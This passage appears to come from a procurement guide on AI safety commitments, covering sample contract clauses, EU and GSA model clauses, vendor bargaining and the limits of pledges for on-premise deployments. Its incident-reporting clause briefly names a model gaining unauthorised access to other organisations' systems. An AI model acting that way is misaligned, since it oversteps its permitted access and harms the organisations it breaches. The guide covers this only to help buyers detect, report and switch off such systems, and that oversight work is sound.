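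Counting silence as failure has the opposite effect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored missing public evidence as zero and defended relying on companies' own publications as fair, because companies then control their scores by deciding what to publish. That is reasonable for a public ranking, but a buyer can do better by sending every supplier the same written question, such as "In the past 12 months, has any of your models gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and how many test runs did you review to find out?" Finding nothing in 100 runs is a much weaker answer than finding three incidents in 100,000 runs.

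Readers also commonly miss documents that exist only in Chinese. The White House researchers found that even well-known companies often take down web pages or bury them several layers deep. With a Chinese company, a reader also has to search under the right name. Zhipu calls itself Z.ai abroad and files reports as Knowledge Atlas, and its Chinese name appears as 智谱 on the mainland but as 智譜 in Hong Kong filings. If an English search finds nothing, the score should be "unknown" rather than zero. Zhipu's missing framework is safer to score because the company told the Future of Life Institute that it hadn't published one.

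Readers may also mistake a certificate for a test result. On its transparency page, Anthropic lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate among its methods of assessing risk and describes such certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". The certificate covers the company's management system, not Claude itself, so it gets no credit for independent testing on the sheet. A test report would name the model version, the tester, the dangers tested and the results.

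The last error is to assume from one costly act that a company generally behaves that way. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was unusual, and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that other model makers had agreed to the "all lawful use" standard. But Anthropic did not always choose the stricter option after its refusal in February, as its draft bill in October showed.

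It can also be hard to judge from the headlines how much a company sacrificed by an act. The *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026), in which a federal court in California ruled for the company, notes that the department kept negotiating immediately after it acted against Anthropic, writing "we are very close here". Government officials were also discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. The dispute was serious, but it didn't end the relationship, as the word "blacklisting" suggests it did. For these reasons, the sheet gives 2 points only for several sacrifices of different kinds.

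### Clauses that don't depend on trust

A buyer doesn't have to settle whether a supplier is sincere if the contract lets the buyer notice a broken promise and leave. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate notice when promised protections change materially, a right to have problems fixed, and an exit where feasible. A contract could put this advice into practice as follows, with numbers that the two sides would negotiate:

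> 1. Annex A contains the supplier's safety framework as it stood on March 1, 2027. Annex B lists the promises in it that the customer relies on. The supplier will keep those promises for every model it provides under this contract.
> 2. The supplier will give 60 days' notice before it weakens a promise in Annex B, loosens a model's safeguards or withdraws a model. If it must act sooner to prevent harm, it will give notice within 24 hours of acting.
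> 3. The supplier will report every safety incident within 72 hours of discovering it, even if the incident didn't affect the customer. Safety incidents include the theft of model weights, a model's unauthorised access to other systems, and any breach of a promise in Annex B. The supplier will check its records for such incidents at least once a month.
> 4. The customer, or a tester it chooses, may test the system as deployed at any time. Before a replacement model takes over, the customer may test it for 30 days while the old one stays available.
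> 5. If the supplier breaks any of these terms or weakens a promise in Annex B, the customer may end the contract without penalty and recover prepaid fees. The supplier will keep the current model running for up to 180 days while the customer moves, unless that would be unsafe.

The first clause ties the contract to a specific version of the framework because frameworks change quickly. A contract signed in March 2026 that referred to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy without naming a version would have referred to version 3.1 from April 2 and version 3.4 from July 8. A developer with thousands of customers can't run a separate safety policy for each, so it will insist on being able to revise the policy. The contract allows revisions but gives the customer notice and a way to leave the contract.

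If the 72 hours begin when the supplier discovers an incident, a supplier could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. The monthly check in the third clause is meant to prevent this. The laws in California and New York also set deadlines, but they require reports to the state, not to customers.

The right to end the contract is more useful here than a right to damages. A customer usually has to prove a loss to get damages, and a skipped safety test may cause no loss that anyone can measure. The customer can leave without that proof, but it needs another supplier to switch to, so it should keep a second supplier's model working on at least some of its tasks.

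No single customer can do much about models it doesn't buy. A hospital's contract won't stop a developer from training a dangerous model and using it internally. The hospital could put the developer's promise about this in Annex B and end the contract if the developer breaks that promise, but the hospital might never find out.

### The terms that public buyers use

Public bodies in the European Union can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which they attach to a contract as a schedule. High-risk AI is the AI Act's category for systems with sensitive uses, such as recruitment. The Commission also provides a light version for other systems and a commentary (*Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*). It describes the clauses as a working document that doesn't state its official position, and their use is voluntary.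 The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, still expects them to influence private contracts (*EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*).

The current American contract clause comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies. It took effect on October 19, 2026, and covers purchases of language models and similar products that handle government data. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations. It therefore remains policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

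| What the buyer needs | EU model clauses | GSA clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of changes | Updated risk documents without delay | Notice within seven days of identifying a change that weakens safeguards or accuracy |
| Time to try a replacement | No fixed period | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days' access to a major new version and 15 to a minor one |
| Incident reports | A reporting procedure, with no deadline | Notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause |
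| Testing | Before delivery, in the buyer's own environment if it asks, plus a yearly audit | The government's own automated tests on the system as deployed |
| Exit | The supplier is in default if it doesn't fix defects in the time the buyer sets | The government can suspend use of the model at any time |

The EU clauses can give sales language legal consequences. They define a system's intended purpose partly by the supplier's promotional materials and statements, and the supplier must assess and test the system for that purpose. Buyers should therefore keep these materials, because a supplier whose brochure recommends a model for sorting emergency calls will find it hard to argue later that it didn't have to test it for that use.

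The buyer can also audit the supplier once a year, and again after any substantial modification, and publish the conclusions. It normally pays a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes no fee if the audit finds that the supplier hasn't met its obligations. The main weakness is that the supplier only has to reduce risks to a level that it judges acceptable itself. A buyer that wants to influence that level should write its own limits into an annex.

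Procurement law specialist Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, called the 2025 update "really minor" and found that the commentary does little to explain how to put the clauses into practice. The clauses also don't specify which version of the supplier's safety framework applies, so a buyer has to add that.

The GSA clause sets more precise deadlines but uses weaker wording. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that "reasonable efforts" to provide a successor model don't guarantee access to it. The seven-day notice period starts when the supplier identifies a change, so the agency may learn that a safeguard is weaker only after its staff have used the new version. Zava would still copy this notice requirement into private contracts, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

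Many organisations buy AI through a cloud provider or an integrator, which doesn't control the model. If the developer retires a model, the GSA clause requires the contractor only to pass on the news within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. These buyers should ask for the developer's own notice.

Two more of GSA's terms are worth copying. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Without such a term, a supplier's standard terms might override what its negotiators promised. When the contract ends, the supplier must also delete government data and custom developments, including the weights of models it fine-tuned for the government, and document the deletion.

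### Which terms large vendors accept

GSA published drafts and took comments, so outsiders can see which terms the industry opposed. An early draft would have given the government a licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", banned foreign AI components and made contractors pay uncapped decommissioning costs. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes how GSA softened these terms in June. It narrowed the licence to the work in the contract, replaced the ban with a preference for American models, and gave contractors a chance to fix problems before they owed anything. It also confirmed that contractors need not hand over source code, model weights or trade secrets.

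Vendors still objected. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others complained in August about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and about a requirement to follow "unbiased AI principles". PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, said some duties that the clause passed down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. In the final text, GSA mostly dropped the phrase about unbiased principles and capped decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. But while the June draft let the government suspend a model until the supplier fixed its performance, the final clause allows suspension at any time.

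| Term | How vendors are likely to respond |
| --- | --- |
| Notice soon after a change | Accept |
| A few weeks' access to old and new models together | Accept, as "reasonable efforts" |
| Buyer's own tests on the deployed system | Accept |
| Written proof of deletion | Accept |
| Capped payment for the cost of leaving | Accept if they first get a chance to fix the problem |
| Unlimited liability | Resist |
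| Source code or model weights | Refuse |
| Use for any lawful purpose | Most large developers accept it for the Pentagon; Anthropic refused |

This table is an inference from what survived in the GSA clause and from the Pentagon dispute. A hospital has far less bargaining power than the federal government. The clause is also less than two months old, so there is little evidence yet of how well suppliers comply. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that even some commenters relieved by the final text worried about how it would work in practice.

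Some vendors already offer more than the clause requires. Zava notes that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice, telling them on September 30 that it would retire one of its Claude models on November 30. A buyer should have no trouble getting a vendor to commit to its existing practice in the contract. Vendors also make concessions when they need the other party, as Anthropic did on liability with some of its outside evaluators.

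A supplier's refusal of a contract term can also be informative. Refusing unlimited damages reveals little, because almost any company would. But a right to leave if the supplier breaks its own published promises poses very little risk to a supplier that expects to keep them, and more to one that doesn't. If a supplier refuses this term, the buyer should ask which promise it is worried about.

Buyers may hear less about refusals in future. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the appeals court's decision against Anthropic could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Defense Department.

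### What on-premise deployment does to a pledge

Many safety pledges assume that the developer runs the model. Anthropic, for example, promises on its transparency page to update its detection methods based on how people use its models. It can do that when requests pass through its own systems. When a ministry installs a model on its own machines, the supplier usually can't see the requests, so it can't watch for misuse.

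The Pentagon case shows how complete this separation can be. The government argued that Anthropic might use its control over Claude as an "operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic replied that it had no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deployed it in classified settings, as Axios reported in April. An Anthropic executive told the court that staff couldn't see military users' prompts or log in to change or disable a model. Anthropic could update the model only if the government and its cloud provider approved, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026).

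Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying that it could sabotage a customer, but the technical description is plausible for a closed network. The facts that made the company less threatening to the Pentagon also made some of its safety promises impossible to keep there. For example, Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but by its own account it could not have seen whether anyone was using Claude for that purpose.

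| Pledge | What happens on the buyer's machines | What the contract should add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test models before release | The pledge still holds, but the buyer's settings may change the results | Repeat the tests after installation |
| Detect and block misuse | The supplier can't see the requests | The buyer runs the filters and keeps the logs |
| Repair weak safeguards | The repair waits until the buyer installs it | A deadline for installing safety updates |
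| Withdraw a dangerous model | The supplier can only ask | A named official who can switch it off |
| Report incidents | The supplier may never learn of them | A duty on the buyer to report them |
| Protect model weights from theft | The buyer's security now matters as much as the supplier's | Security requirements for both sides |

The EU model clauses partly address this. The supplier must keep logs only to the extent that it controls them, so it may not have to keep any when the system runs on the buyer's own machines. But it must build in a way for the buyer's staff to stop the system safely, which works wherever the model runs. A sovereign buyer should appoint the person who will use this control, because nobody at the supplier can operate it.

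Zhipu's claim that it can withdraw a model within 12 hours probably describes the service it hosts itself. Zhipu also publishes the weights of many of its models, and it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A ministry with an on-premise system should ask whether the 12 hours apply to its own installation. If they do, Zhipu has some way to access the ministry's machines, and the ministry has less control than it paid for. If they don't, the ministry has to be able to withdraw the model itself and should practise doing so.
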